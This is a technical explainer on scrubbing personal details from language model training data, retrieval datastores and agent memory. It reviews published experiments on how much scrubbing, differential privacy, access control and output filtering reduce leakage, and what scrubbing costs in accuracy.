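The undefended models leaked less on the other two sets. Extraction recovered 7% of the names in the emails and 14% of those in the reviews, while inference from 100 candidates succeeded 50% of the time on the emails and 28% on the reviews. Lukas and colleagues attributed the higher inference rates on court cases and emails to their structure, with the same names recurring in similar sentences. Larger models leaked more of the names in the court cases, with extraction recovering 9% from the smallest GPT-2, 13% from the next size up and 23% from GPT-2 Large. All of these models are tiny by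 current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much a model the shop would use today might leak. The comparison between defences is more likely to still apply.

### What the zero leaves out

The same software decided which details to remove and which counted as leaks. If it failed to recognise the surname "Adomite" in a court case, the name would stay in the training text, and the model could memorise and print it. But the name would also be missing from the list of secrets, so nobody would count the leak.

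The zero result is still somewhat informative. If the software caught a name in one passage and missed it in another, the name would be both on the list and in the scrubbed text. The attack could have recovered such names, and to the nearest percentage point it recovered none. But the experiment can't detect names that the software never recognises, which are the ones a scrubber's owner should worry about most. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their figures a lower bound on leakage.

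A rough calculation shows how much the zero could hide. They cite tests on court judgments in which detectors found 84% to 93% of personal details after training on hand-labelled judgments, and 77% without such training. If the missed names leaked as readily as names did from the undefended model, the share of all names that extraction recovers from the scrubbed model would be

(1 − recall) × 23%

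which is 1.6% at a recall of 93%, 3.7% at 84% and 5.3% at 77%. The model trained with differential privacy gave up 3%. On these assumptions, scrubbing alone might stop no more extraction than differential privacy alone, even though the table has 0% for one and 3% for the other.

A better experiment would have people label the training text and a separate automatic detector scrub it. The researchers would train a model on the scrubbed text, attack it, and score the attack against the human labels, so that the score would include names the detector missed. Lukas and colleagues considered the Text Anonymization Benchmark for this purpose, but its 1,268 court cases were too few to train a useful model with differential privacy. A plain comparison of scrubbed and unscrubbed training doesn't need differential privacy, so it could use a fairly small hand-labelled set.

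### Planting secrets the detector misses

Researchers can avoid the labelling by inserting their own secrets, known as canaries, because they then know where each one is and whether the detector caught it. In *Just Fine-tune Twice*, Shi, Shea and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier test with the planted ID number 341752 on GPT-2, comparing runs in which the detector caught all ten copies with runs in which it missed them.

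They measured memorisation by exposure, which depends on how high the model ranks the planted number among all the numbers it could have been:

exposure = log₂(possible values) − log₂(rank)

There are a million six-digit numbers. If the model assigns the planted number the highest probability, the number's rank is 1 and its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, so an attacker could extract it. If the number ranks halfway down, its exposure is 1.

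Exposure stayed low throughout training when the detector caught the number, but rose as training continued when the detector missed it. This demonstrates what Lukas and colleagues could only infer, that a model trained on imperfectly scrubbed text memorises what the scrubber left behind. Adding a little noise during training on the scrubbed text, as in DP-SGD, kept exposure low even though the detector had missed all ten copies.

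How much noise to add depends on how much the detector misses, which was hard to estimate precisely. Shi, Shea and colleagues estimated that the detector's recall was between 63% and 97%, based on small hand-checked samples of customer-service conversations, which are similar to the shop's own text.

A canary test can also understate leakage if the canary is hard to memorise. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a paper about running many experiments within one training run, compares two kinds of canary that each appeared only once and reports large differences in how much leakage they revealed. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), a language model writes the canaries, with settings that make its text unusually varied. These canaries look unlike the private training data but are still natural enough for the model under test to memorise easily.

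Canaries used to test scrubbing also have to be as hard to detect as real secrets. An ID number in a stock sentence tests the model's memory, but a detector would usually catch it. The shop could instead plant invented customers with surnames like Adomite, phone numbers without any introduction, and remarks about illnesses. It would run its normal scrubber over everything, train the model, and count how many of the canaries the scrubber missed could be extracted.

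None of these experiments involved training a current model on automatically scrubbed text and scoring the leaks against human labels. Scrubbing is still a standard defence to test. For example, Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned models on scrubbed medical and legal conversations to defend against their reconstruction attack.

### How repetition changes the risk

Details that scrubbing misses are more likely to leak the more often they appear in the training text. In the experiments by Lukas and colleagues, a name that appeared twice as often leaked about twice as often. Most names in the court cases appeared only once or twice, but a few recurred so often that the average was 4.7 appearances. In the emails, the average was 11.7. Names that appeared only once could still leak from the undefended models, but none leaked from the models trained with differential privacy.

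This affects which kind of detector error does more harm. In the earlier example of a million names, a detector with 97% recall missed either one or two mentions each of about 26,000 people, or all ten mentions each of 3,000 people. Under the proportional rule, the model would print real names equally often in both cases, but each person in the smaller group would be roughly nine times as exposed as each person in the larger one.

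The proportional rule may understate leakage in the second case. Lukas and colleagues note that earlier work on models trained from scratch found that leakage of repeated passages grew faster than the number of copies. If leakage grew with the square of that number, the 3,000 people would account for almost eight times as much total leakage as the 26,000. In the German hospital records that Szep and colleagues used, the link between copies and leakage was much weaker, so the relationship probably depends on the text and the training.

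Removing duplicate passages before training also helps. Shi, Shea and colleagues recommend it because a detector that misses a repeated secret once is likely to miss it every time. However, deduplication would not remove a phone number repeated in differently worded emails.

### Removing some addresses changes which others leak

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* that the risk from a detail the scrubber misses depends on what else it removed. The calculations so far have treated each missed detail separately. The researchers inserted email addresses from Enron into Wikipedia articles, each address exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on those articles. They then prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of ordinary web text and searched its output for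 the addresses.

In one experiment, researchers trained ten models, the first on text containing a random tenth of the addresses, the second on the same tenth plus another, and so on. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained with half of them and 283 from the model trained with all of them, so doubling the number of addresses raised the number of leaks about fivefold.

Read in reverse, this is encouraging for a scrubber that finds only some of the addresses. Since the order was random, about half of the 283, or roughly 140, should belong to the half that the smaller model also saw:

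| Addresses extracted | Nothing removed | Half removed |
|---|---|---|
| From the half that was removed | about 140 | 0 |
| From the half that stayed | about 140 | 57 |
| Total | 283 | 57 |

Removing half the addresses prevented about 80% of the leaks, because many of the remaining addresses also stopped leaking. The effect was larger for the first tenth of the addresses, which leaked more than seven times as often when the other nine tenths were present as when they were absent. At that rate, a scrubber that removed a random 90% of the addresses would cut the leaks from 283 to about 4, whereas a proportional reduction would leave 28. If names in court cases behave the same way, the estimate of 1.6% to 5.3% for the scrubbed GPT-2 is too high.

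This evidence has three limitations. Detectors don't miss addresses at random, and the ones they miss might resemble one another more than a random sample would. Borkar and colleagues left addresses out altogether, whereas most scrubbers replace them with placeholders. The fivefold increase occurred when the model sampled at random from its 40 most likely next tokens. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, leaks still rose considerably, but not faster than the number of addresses.

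Some people's risk also goes up, which the average doesn't show. In a second experiment, Borkar and colleagues extracted all the addresses they could, deleted them from the training text, retrained from the original GPT-2 and tried the same prompts again. The new model didn't produce the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the old one hadn't. They deleted those too and repeated the process until the same prompts produced nothing new, which took four rounds of retraining. Earlier work on image classifiers had named this pattern the onion effect, because removing one layer of memorised examples exposes another.

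Chance could explain some of the new addresses that leak after others are deleted, since two models trained on identical text don't memorise exactly the same things. Borkar and colleagues therefore trained five more models on the unchanged text, and these leaked fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. This matters for scrubbing because addresses are removed before anyone knows which ones the model would have leaked.

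The newly exposed addresses were already close to leaking from the first model, which could predict them more easily than addresses that never leaked and nearly as easily as those it did leak. The deletion experiments used greedy decoding, and in other tests sampling could extract up to 800 times as many addresses from the same prompts. Some of the people who seemed safe at first may therefore have already been at risk from an attacker who made more attempts, so the deletions may have created less new risk than the result suggests.

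Suppose the shop finds that its model leaks 50 addresses. It scrubs them and retrains, and the new model leaks 10 others. Total leakage has fallen by 80%, which is a good reason to scrub. But if Marta's address is one of the 10, scrubbing the others has exposed it, and tests on the old model would not have found the leak. So the shop has to repeat its extraction tests after every change to the scrubber or the data, using several kinds of prompts and decoding methods.

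### Fragments that bring an address back

The order of training also matters. Borkar and colleagues tested copies of their model saved at regular intervals during training. Some addresses couldn't be extracted right after the model saw them but could be after it trained on different text. They call this assisted memorisation, and in their settings it accounted for up to a third of the addresses that leaked. It also occurred in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, both much more recent than GPT-2.

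Overlapping text usually triggered these late leaks. An address such as john.mccarthy@gmail.com became extractable after the model was trained on more text containing "John" or "McCarthy". To test this, the researchers took 177 addresses that had leaked late, removed the overlapping passages that came just before each leak in the training text, and retrained the model. All but 10 of the addresses stopped leaking.

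This is a reason to remove names even when the goal is only to protect contact details. Suppose the scrubber misses marta.lindqvist@example.com in one email. Every "Marta" and "Lindqvist" left elsewhere could help the model reproduce the address, including those in text the shop adds a year later. Replacing the name with a consistent surrogate would avoid this overlap, though an invented "Helen Marsh" could in principle help the model reproduce the address of a real customer with that name.

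### Clinical models

Hospitals have the strongest reasons to scrub, but early experiments on clinical models found little leakage. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) used MIMIC-III, a large collection of hospital notes with the names already removed. They inserted invented names to imitate unscrubbed notes, then trained BERT on them. BERT is an older language model that fills in blanked-out words instead of continuing a text.

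They then had the model complete sentences of the form "Mr. [name] is a patient with [blank]", and ranked possible illnesses by how well each fitted the blank. The ranking had an AUC of 0.61, while listing the most common illnesses first scored 0.93. Patients' surnames appeared in only 0.3% of sentences, so the researchers trained another model with the patient's name in front of every sentence. Its AUC was 0.62. The model had learned something about illnesses in general but almost nothing about which patients had which illnesses.

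In *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?*, Vakili and Dalianis (2021) looked for links between patients and illnesses in large samples of text generated by clinical BERT models. In 2023, they still knew of no successful extraction of training data from any BERT model.

These results are about BERT and don't carry over to models that generate text. Lehman and colleagues warned that models like GPT-2 might memorise more. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu, 2021) found more leakage from GPT-2 than from BERT, and from larger models than from smaller ones.

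In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to diagnose illnesses, using 10,000 unscrubbed inpatient records from the Yale New Haven hospitals. A detector searched 10,000 of the model's outputs for protected health information, the American legal term for identifying details in medical records, and people checked every hit against the patient's notes. The model had reproduced 3,192 such details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names belonged to doctors, such as radiologists who had signed reports.

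Li and colleagues also did what was missing from the GPT-2 experiments and read some of the output themselves. They chose 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records, and found 128 sensitive details that the detector hadn't reported:

| Kind of detail | Number |
|---|---|
| Protected information that the detector missed | 30 |
| Laboratory findings and medicines | 36 |
| Family members | 34 |
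| Histories of alcohol or drug use and similar | 19 |
| Hospitals and physicians | 9 |

Of the 30 misses, 23 were mentions of a patient's gender, 5 were dates or ages, 2 were locations, and none was a patient's name. In this sample, scoring with a detector gave a fairly accurate picture of the direct identifiers but almost no picture of anything else. A scrubber built on the same detector would have left most of the 128 details in the training text. How much harm those details do without a name depends on whether a reader can still work out whom they describe.

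Language models can memorise and reproduce long passages from notes that have been carefully scrubbed. Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA 13B, a medical model whose developers trained it on MIMIC-III with the names removed. Given the first 50 tokens of a note, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the general-purpose Llama 2. Hospital notes contain many standard phrases, so not all of these matches are about a particular patient.

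A hospital also cannot fix an unscrubbed model by fine-tuning it further on clean text. When Li and colleagues compared a medical model before and after fine-tuning, up to 87% of the memorised passages were common to both versions. Stopping training early wouldn't have solved the problem in the Yale experiment either, because memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

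### Who was in the training data

Scrubbing reduced the extraction of names from GPT-2 to zero, but an attacker could still tell fairly reliably whether a given sentence had been in the training text. The table lists this membership inference result as 0.82.

In *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails for Pseudonymizing Data*, Vakili and Dalianis (2023) took a BERT model trained on hospital notes with surrogate names and assumed that the surrogates had perfectly replaced the real ones. They made a second copy of the notes with different names to represent the real notes. The model had never seen any of the names in that copy, so there was no risk of it leaking them.

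A membership attack on both versions, using 236,114 sentences that contained names, had an AUC of 0.882 for the exact training sentences and 0.865 for the same sentences with names the model had never seen. Perfect scrubbing made almost no difference because the attack relies on all the words in a sentence, and the name is only one or two of them.

A high membership score is therefore poor evidence that a scrubber has missed names, and a small improvement in the score doesn't show that scrubbing has failed. But the attack can still leak information. If Marta's former employer has a copy of a letter from her Crohn's clinic, the employer might be able to confirm that the clinic's model trained on it, however well the clinic removed her name. In the GPT-2 experiments, only differential privacy made the attack no better than guessing.

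The attack needs favourable conditions, though. Shi, Shea and colleagues got only about 60% accuracy against unprotected models. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the standard attack found no signal in ordinary text that the model had seen once during pretraining. The risk is greatest when a model is trained several times on a small, distinctive collection, as is likely when a clinic fine-tunes a model on its own letters.

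## Experiments on scrubbed datastores

A retrieval system looks up stored text for every question, so deleting a detail from the datastore should stop the system from leaking it. Huang and colleagues first tested this in 2023. Scrubbing worked for phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses, but only when they also scrubbed the text used to fine-tune the model.

### Looking up the next word

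The experiments used nearest-neighbour language models, which consult a datastore before writing each token. Each entry in the store pairs a key, which is an embedding of some stored words, with a value, which is the token that came next. If the shop stores Marta's email, one entry has a key computed from "Could you ring me on" and the value "01632".

Given a prompt x, the software embeds it, finds the k stored keys closest to it, and turns their distances into a probability for each possible next token y:

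p_kNN(y | x) = Σ exp(−dᵢ/t) over neighbours whose value is y ÷ Σ exp(−dᵢ/t) over all k neighbours

Here dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, and t is a temperature that controls how much the closest neighbours dominate. The software then mixes this with the language model's own prediction, using a weight λ:

p(y | x) = λ × p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y | x)

Suppose an attacker types "Please ring me on", with λ = 0.25, t = 1 and three neighbours at distances 1, 1 and 2. The two nearest neighbours come from emails Marta wrote and hold "01632", and the third holds a different token. The language model alone gives "01632" a probability of 0.001.

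```
weights of the neighbours   exp(-1) = 0.368   exp(-1) = 0.368   exp(-2) = 0.135
retrieved probability       (0.368 + 0.368) / (0.368 + 0.368 + 0.135) = 0.845
mixture                     0.25 × 0.845 + 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.21
after scrubbing the values  0.25 × 0     + 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.0008
```

Scrubbing makes the token about 280 times less likely, and the placeholder now gets the probability that the two neighbours gave the token. The remaining 0.0008 comes from the language model, and it is small only because this model was not trained on the email. A model fine-tuned on the unscrubbed email might give the token a probability of 0.5. The mixture would then give it a probability of at least 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.38, however thoroughly the datastore was scrubbed.

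### Enron emails and GPT-2

Huang and colleagues used about 500,000 Enron emails as the private text and the smallest GPT-2 as the model. They used regular expressions to find 1,621 different phone numbers, 758 email addresses and 1,396 web addresses in the training emails. The attacker, who could only query the finished system, prompted it with phrases that often come before such details, such as "I can be reached at". The attacker generated 10,000 continuations and kept the 1,000 most suspicious, meaning those with much lower perplexity under the target system than under a model that had never seen the emails.

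| System | Perplexity | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 30.28 | 0 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 |
| GPT-2 with the emails as a datastore | 18.41 | 35 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with the datastore | 16.12 | 54 |

Storing the emails without training on them leaked slightly more than fine-tuning did, but it gave better predictions. The highest count of leaked details, 54, is only about 1.4% of the 3,775 in the emails, although an attacker could generate far more than 10,000 continuations.

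Giving the datastore more weight (a higher λ) improved predictions but increased leakage. Consulting more neighbours improved predictions and reduced leakage, because each private entry then contributed less to the prediction.

The researchers next scrubbed the datastore with each of the three replacements described earlier. They also varied which parts of the model they trained on scrubbed text. A nearest-neighbour model has a key encoder, which embeds the stored text, and a query encoder, which embeds the prompt. Normally one fine-tuned model does both jobs, but Huang and colleagues split them, so that one could come from the original emails and the other from the scrubbed ones. This table gives the number of details recovered, with perplexity in brackets:

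| Replacement | Both encoders scrubbed | Only the query encoder | Only the key encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-document marker | 0 (16.83) | 0 (16.24) | 16 (16.32) |
| Fixed dummy | 0 (16.51) | 0 (16.29) | 22 (16.16) |
| Random public value | 0 (16.38) | 1 (16.29) | 23 (16.20) |

Scrubbing everything cut the leaks from 54 to 0 and raised perplexity only slightly, from 16.12 to between 16.38 and 16.83. Scrubbing only the key encoder left 16 to 23 leaks because the query encoder is also the language model that supplies p_LM. If it has memorised phone numbers from the original emails, it can output them whatever the datastore contains. The key encoder only turns stored text into vectors, so it can't directly output what it has memorised. Training it on the original emails therefore did little harm and kept perplexity within 0.2 of the unprotected system's.

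Many businesses connect a datastore to a model they haven't fine-tuned, so the datastore is their main concern. A business that also fine-tunes its model on old emails has to scrub both the datastore and the fine-tuning data.

### Whole passages

The count of zero leaks covers only three kinds of detail, all of which simple patterns can find. Huang and colleagues did not remove or count names, towns or illnesses. They also seem to have used the same patterns to scrub the text and to count the leaks, so the count would miss any detail that the scrubber missed.

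They also tested an attacker who tries to reconstruct whole emails. From 100,000 continuations, they kept the 5,000 most suspicious and compared each with the closest real email using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A score above 0.5 counted as a good reconstruction. The fine-tuned model produced 656 good reconstructions with the datastore and still produced 620 without it.

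Scrubbing needs a list of things to remove, and an attack on whole passages gives no such list. The researchers therefore tried replacing the private datastore with public text, and training the encoders in different ways:

| Datastore and encoders | Perplexity | Good reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Private store, both encoders fine-tuned on the emails | 16.12 | 656 |
| Public store, both encoders fine-tuned on the emails | 21.46 | 561 |
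| Public store, key encoder trained on mixed text | 21.43 | 498 |
| Public store, both encoders trained with differential privacy (ε = 10) | 22.83 | 540 |
| Public store, query encoder never trained on the emails | 31.57 | 54 |

Most of these measures prevented less than a quarter of the reconstructions and lost much of the improvement in perplexity. The measure in the last row did worse than plain GPT-2 with no datastore, which had a lower perplexity (30.28) and leaked nothing. A second dataset of medical transcriptions gave similar results.

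### When the system retrieves full documents

Retrieval-augmented generation is now much more common than nearest-neighbour models, and it can expose more, because it pastes whole passages into the prompt. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, attacked both designs using Enron emails and GPT-2, with ten attempts per query. The unprotected nearest-neighbour model leaked 13 details, all of them web addresses. Ordinary retrieval leaked 217, including 125 phone numbers. (The 13 isn't comparable with the 54 above, since the attacks differed.)

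Their remedy leaves the stored text unchanged. They multiply the embeddings of documents and queries by the same secret random matrix, which roughly preserves their similarities but can change which close match ranks first. With ordinary retrieval, leaks fell from 217 to 3 and perplexity rose from 1.58 to 2.05. The effect on answers depended on the model. On questions about court cases, a Qwen model lost about two points of F1, a measure of how well an answer matches the correct one, while a smaller Llama model fell from 97 to 67. The attacker in these tests saw only the system's answers, and the method offers no protection if somebody copies the store.

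Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, changed the stored text itself. They used questions about Enron emails and doctor-patient conversations. Full redaction replaces every entity the detector finds with a general phrase such as "a medication". Their own method replaces only entities that score above a threshold. An entity's score goes up if hiding it makes the passage less revealing, and down if the entity is close to the passage's topic or if hiding it would change the passage's embedding a lot.

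These are the Enron results with one of their three embedding models:

| Stored emails | Private details leaked | Match with the correct answer (ROUGE-L) | Top five emails still retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | 0.69 | 100% |
| Full redaction | not given | 0.27 | 46% |
| Selective replacement | 33% | 0.45 | 74% |
| Noisy replacement of every entity | 48% | 0.33 | 60% |
| Paraphrase | 26% | 0.12 | 50% |

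Redaction can hurt a retrieval system in two ways. Once Marta's name is removed from her email, a question about "the Lindqvist refund" no longer leads to it, and even if the system does find the email, the answer may be among the deleted words. This explains why redaction can ruin answers here although it barely affected perplexity for Huang and colleagues. They removed three kinds of contact detail, while full redaction removes everything the detector recognises.

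Selective replacement roughly halved the leakage on the emails, while the model's answers kept nearly two-thirds of their original match with the correct ones. On the medical conversations, leakage fell from 23% to 17%. Zhu and colleagues describe the protection as comparable to full anonymisation, but they report no leakage rate for full redaction to support this. A third of the private details in the emails remained recoverable. The evaluation counted only entities that their detector had found, and when they checked its output by hand, they found that it had missed some in unusual positions.

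The choice of what to keep is also debatable. In the worked example, the method generalises a patient's age and gender but keeps the names of the fertility medicines because they are useful for answering medical questions. In Marta's case, though, a medicine's name could reveal her illness.

### Scrubbing the store or the answer

The shop could leave the store unchanged and scrub each answer just before the customer sees it. Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, compared the two with Presidio as the detector and GPT-4o-mini as the model writing the answers. They used 300 BBC articles, 300 Enron emails and 200 judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark. To measure leakage, they asked the system to list all the private information in a document, and a language model then scored the result from 0 (no leakage) to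 100:

| Method | News: store / answer | Emails: store / answer | Judgments: store / answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 8 / 23 | 31 / 38 | 40 / 57 |
| Type labels | 36 / 29 | 48 / 43 | 59 / 67 |
| Surrogates | 14 / 11 | 30 / 18 | 34 / 26 |

Only the score for deletion from the news articles is close to zero. A separate model did the scoring, so details that Presidio had missed could count as leaks. The test is harsh because the prompt is a direct request for private information and the score includes organisations and dates.

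Bodea and colleagues conclude that scrubbing answers protects privacy less than scrubbing the store. Their scores support this for deletion, but surrogates leaked less when applied to answers on all three datasets, and labels did so on two. The surrogate scores are hard to interpret, however, because surrogates can lower the score without removing any leak. The scoring instructions call for the percentage of names in the answer that come from the original. If two real names remain, they make up 100% of the names after deletion, but only 20% if the answer also contains eight invented ones.

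The system's summaries changed much less when the researchers scrubbed its answers than when they scrubbed the store. With deletion, ROUGE-L similarity to the unscrubbed summaries was 0.93 to 0.96 after scrubbing the answers and only 0.33 to 0.50 after scrubbing the store. Part of this gap arises because the researchers scrubbed an answer by cutting words from a finished summary, whereas after they scrubbed the store the model wrote a new summary, which could have been just as good in different words.

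Filters that look only for copied text are weaker than those that look for personal details. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter against runs of eight matching words. It stopped the model from copying 20 tokens in a row, but an attacker who could ask three questions, choosing each based on the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. An answer such as "Her number starts with 01632" reveals a personal detail without copying enough text to trigger such a filter. Liu and colleagues also describe a defence that screens incoming questions, which blocked attempts in English but let through 7.5% of the leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

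Output filters also slow the system down. Most chatbots show each word as the model produces it, but a filter that needs the complete answer must hold it back until the model finishes. *Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this delay by monitoring the model's internal activity while it writes. After every token, a small classifier estimates whether the answer violates someone's privacy. If the average over the last few tokens passes a threshold, the software interrupts the model and has it rewrite the passage. Averaging reduces false alarms but delays the interruption.

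### Limiting who can retrieve what

Access control limits what each user's search can return. The shop could label Marta's email so that the system retrieves it only for her and for the staff who handle refunds. Another customer's question would then never bring it up, even if every detector missed the mention of Crohn's disease.

| Situation | Scrubbed store | Filtered answers | Access control |
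|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses Marta's number | Any customer may see it | Any customer may see it | Only permitted users can |
| Somebody copies the whole store | Only missed details leak | Everything leaks | Everything leaks |
| A permitted employee is merely curious | Only missed details leak | Only missed details leak | Everything leaks |
| An employee needs to ring her | The number is gone | The filter needs an exception | The number is available |

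The methods fail in different situations, so the shop can benefit from combining them. It could keep the original emails behind access control for staff and give the public chatbot a scrubbed copy. Access control alone doesn't suit the chatbot well, because the shop wants it to learn how to answer one customer from its correspondence with another. Yao and colleagues add that an attacker's questions can look much like ordinary ones, so simple rules for blocking suspicious users may shut out real customers.

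Published experiments rarely measure the same thing, so it is hard to tell which defence works best. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and found that only 21 mainly measured whether protected content got out. Attackers who adapted to the defence still recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that scored copied wording and 33% of those that scored personal details. For access control and similar restrictions, the figure was 4%. The first two groups together contain only 14 papers, and few papers overall tested such attackers, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the researchers tried to break the defences.

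### Agents that keep notes about their users

AI agents that carry out tasks for a user over many sessions often store what they learn. This memory is a datastore about one person, and scrubbing it may remove details the user wants the agent to know, such as their address.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, separate the place where the memory is stored from the place where the secrets are. A small model on the user's own device finds private details and replaces them with numbered labels such as `<EMAIL_1>`. The online service stores and processes only the labelled text. When an answer comes back, the device looks up each label in a local table and puts the real value in. Chen and colleagues compared this with two simpler forms of masking on three widely used memory systems, scoring how many questions about the user each answered correctly:

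| Protection | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| Asterisks, never restored | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |
| Numbered masks without types | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
| Numbered type labels, restored locally | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |

The large losses with asterisks are partly intended, because many questions asked for the private values themselves. Telling the service that a hidden value is an email address, without revealing the address, recovered most of the remaining loss (last two rows).

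Chen and colleagues used their detector's accuracy as a proxy for leakage and didn't attack the stored memories. The detector's recall was 87.2% on their own test conversations and 95.1% on a second set with fewer private details. The first set contains about 750 details per invented user, so up to about 96 details per user could reach the service unmasked. The true number is probably lower, because recall also falls when the detector finds a detail but gives it the wrong type. OpenAI's Privacy Filter had a recall of only 34.3% on the same conversations, but half of them are in Chinese, and many of their details fall outside the filter's eight categories.

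Restoring scrubbed values can fail if a detail appears in a different form. Yuan and Li tested their screen-scrubbing system on phone tasks in two settings. With a table of exact strings, the agent completed 8 and 7 tasks out of 30. With a structured record of each detail, it completed 17 and 20.

*AgentTell* (2026) found that browser agents sometimes stored a secret that played no part in their task, and that a stored secret went on to leak in more than 80% of cases. This is a good reason to scrub text before the agent writes it to memory. Cleaning up later is harder because the agent may already have copied the information into summaries, embeddings and caches, as *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) notes. A search index can also keep "deleted" embeddings until someone rebuilds it, and Liu and colleagues cite work in which an attacker could turn such embeddings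 back into text. In *FORGETMENOT*'s (2026) tests of commercial agents, deleting everything greatly reduced leakage but didn't always end it.

Scrubbing each entry as it arrives can still miss what several entries reveal together. Marta might ask an agent in one session to remind her of her monthly appointment in the Linden building, and in another where to park near the bowel clinic, which is in the same building. She doesn't say in either session that she is a patient at the clinic. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 invented cases of this kind in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, in which no single session reveals the secret but the full history does. When the agent stores the first session, the second doesn't exist yet, so even a perfect detector would have nothing to mark. A later check can compare the records. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*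 (2026) lists, among other protections, one that acts after retrieval and removes the clues linking the records, here the name of the building, before the model writes its answer.

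## What scrubbing costs in usefulness

The shop keeps Marta's email to use it later, and scrubbing can make it less useful. Scrubbing may delete the answer to a later question, and a model trained on scrubbed text may write "[NAME]" to real customers. A detector's false alarms may also remove facts that identify nobody. How much usefulness is lost depends mostly on what the model has to do with the text.

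### When the answer was in the deleted text

Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, measured how far redaction lowers scores on standard tests. Their software replaced names, places, organisations, dates, times, account numbers, email addresses and titles of films and books with labels such as `<NAME>`. Judging by their examples, it replaced measured quantities too. They gave the original and the redacted questions to several models, and then tried removing fewer types of detail. These are the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024:

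| Test | Original | Everything redacted | Fewer types redacted | Types removed in that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? (IMDB) | 95.8% | 95.5% | not tested | |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 96.9% | 44.6% | 90.1% | Names, places, organisations |
| Arithmetic about a passage (DROP) | 92.1% | 54.2% | 79.3% | Names, places, organisations |
| Working out dates | 92.8% | 40.6% | 86.3% | Names |
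| Seven people swap objects: who has what? | 100% | 4.8% | 93% | Places, organisations, dates |

Removing names doesn't change whether a film review is positive or stop anyone solving a maths problem, but removing quantities can make the problem unsolvable. For example, in "Sara worked 3 hours on Monday and 5 hours on Tuesday at £12 an hour. How much did she earn?", the first sentence becomes "[NAME] worked [TIME] on [DATE] and [TIME] on [DATE] at £12 an hour." Nobody can work out the answer without the hours. That is why the maths score recovered to 90.1% once the software left numbers and dates alone. The models are old by now, but a newer one couldn't recover the missing hours either.

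The amount of text redacted matters much less than whether that text is relevant to the task. In a test of causal judgement, 91% of the questions contained redactions, yet Claude's score fell only from 69% to 63%.

The swapping puzzle depends on telling seven people apart by name, and scrubbing replaces every name with `<NAME>`. Claude scored 4.8% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0%, both below the 14% expected from random guessing among seven options. This is probably because both models tended to point out the missing information instead of answering. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, often made up values for the labels and reasoned from those, which sometimes led it to the right answer.

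Better replacements could avoid some of these losses. Numbered labels such as PERSON_1 and PERSON_2 would keep the swapping puzzle solvable. If a customer asks whether 20 May is within 30 days of a purchase on 3 May, the shop could move both dates by the same number of days, and the answer would still be yes.

Removing only the details a question doesn't need also helps. *PII-Bench* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o on 200 descriptions of users. When the researchers masked every personal detail, the answers scored 0.52 for usefulness, measured against the answers to the unmasked text. When they masked only the details irrelevant to the question, the score was 0.89, with 83% of the details still protected. A scrubber that runs before storage can't do this because nobody has asked the question yet, so the shop can only guess which details later tasks will need.

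### Training on one kind of text and using another

Pal and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and BART, an older model from Facebook, on original or redacted text. BART's scores were:

| Test | Trained and tested on original text | Trained and tested on redacted text | Trained on original, tested on redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.9% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
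| Do two questions mean the same? | 90.4% | 88.5% | 83.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 74.9% | 57.7% | 60.2% |

On the paired questions, redacting only the test text lowered the score by 6.6 points. Redacting the training text as well reduced the drop to 1.9 points, because the model had learned to handle redaction labels during training. On SQuAD, redacting the training text as well didn't help, presumably because redaction had removed many of the answers.

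The researchers left out the fourth combination, training on redacted text and testing on original text, because they saw no real use for it. But the shop would do this if it scrubbed its old emails for training and then let the model read customers' new messages as they arrive.

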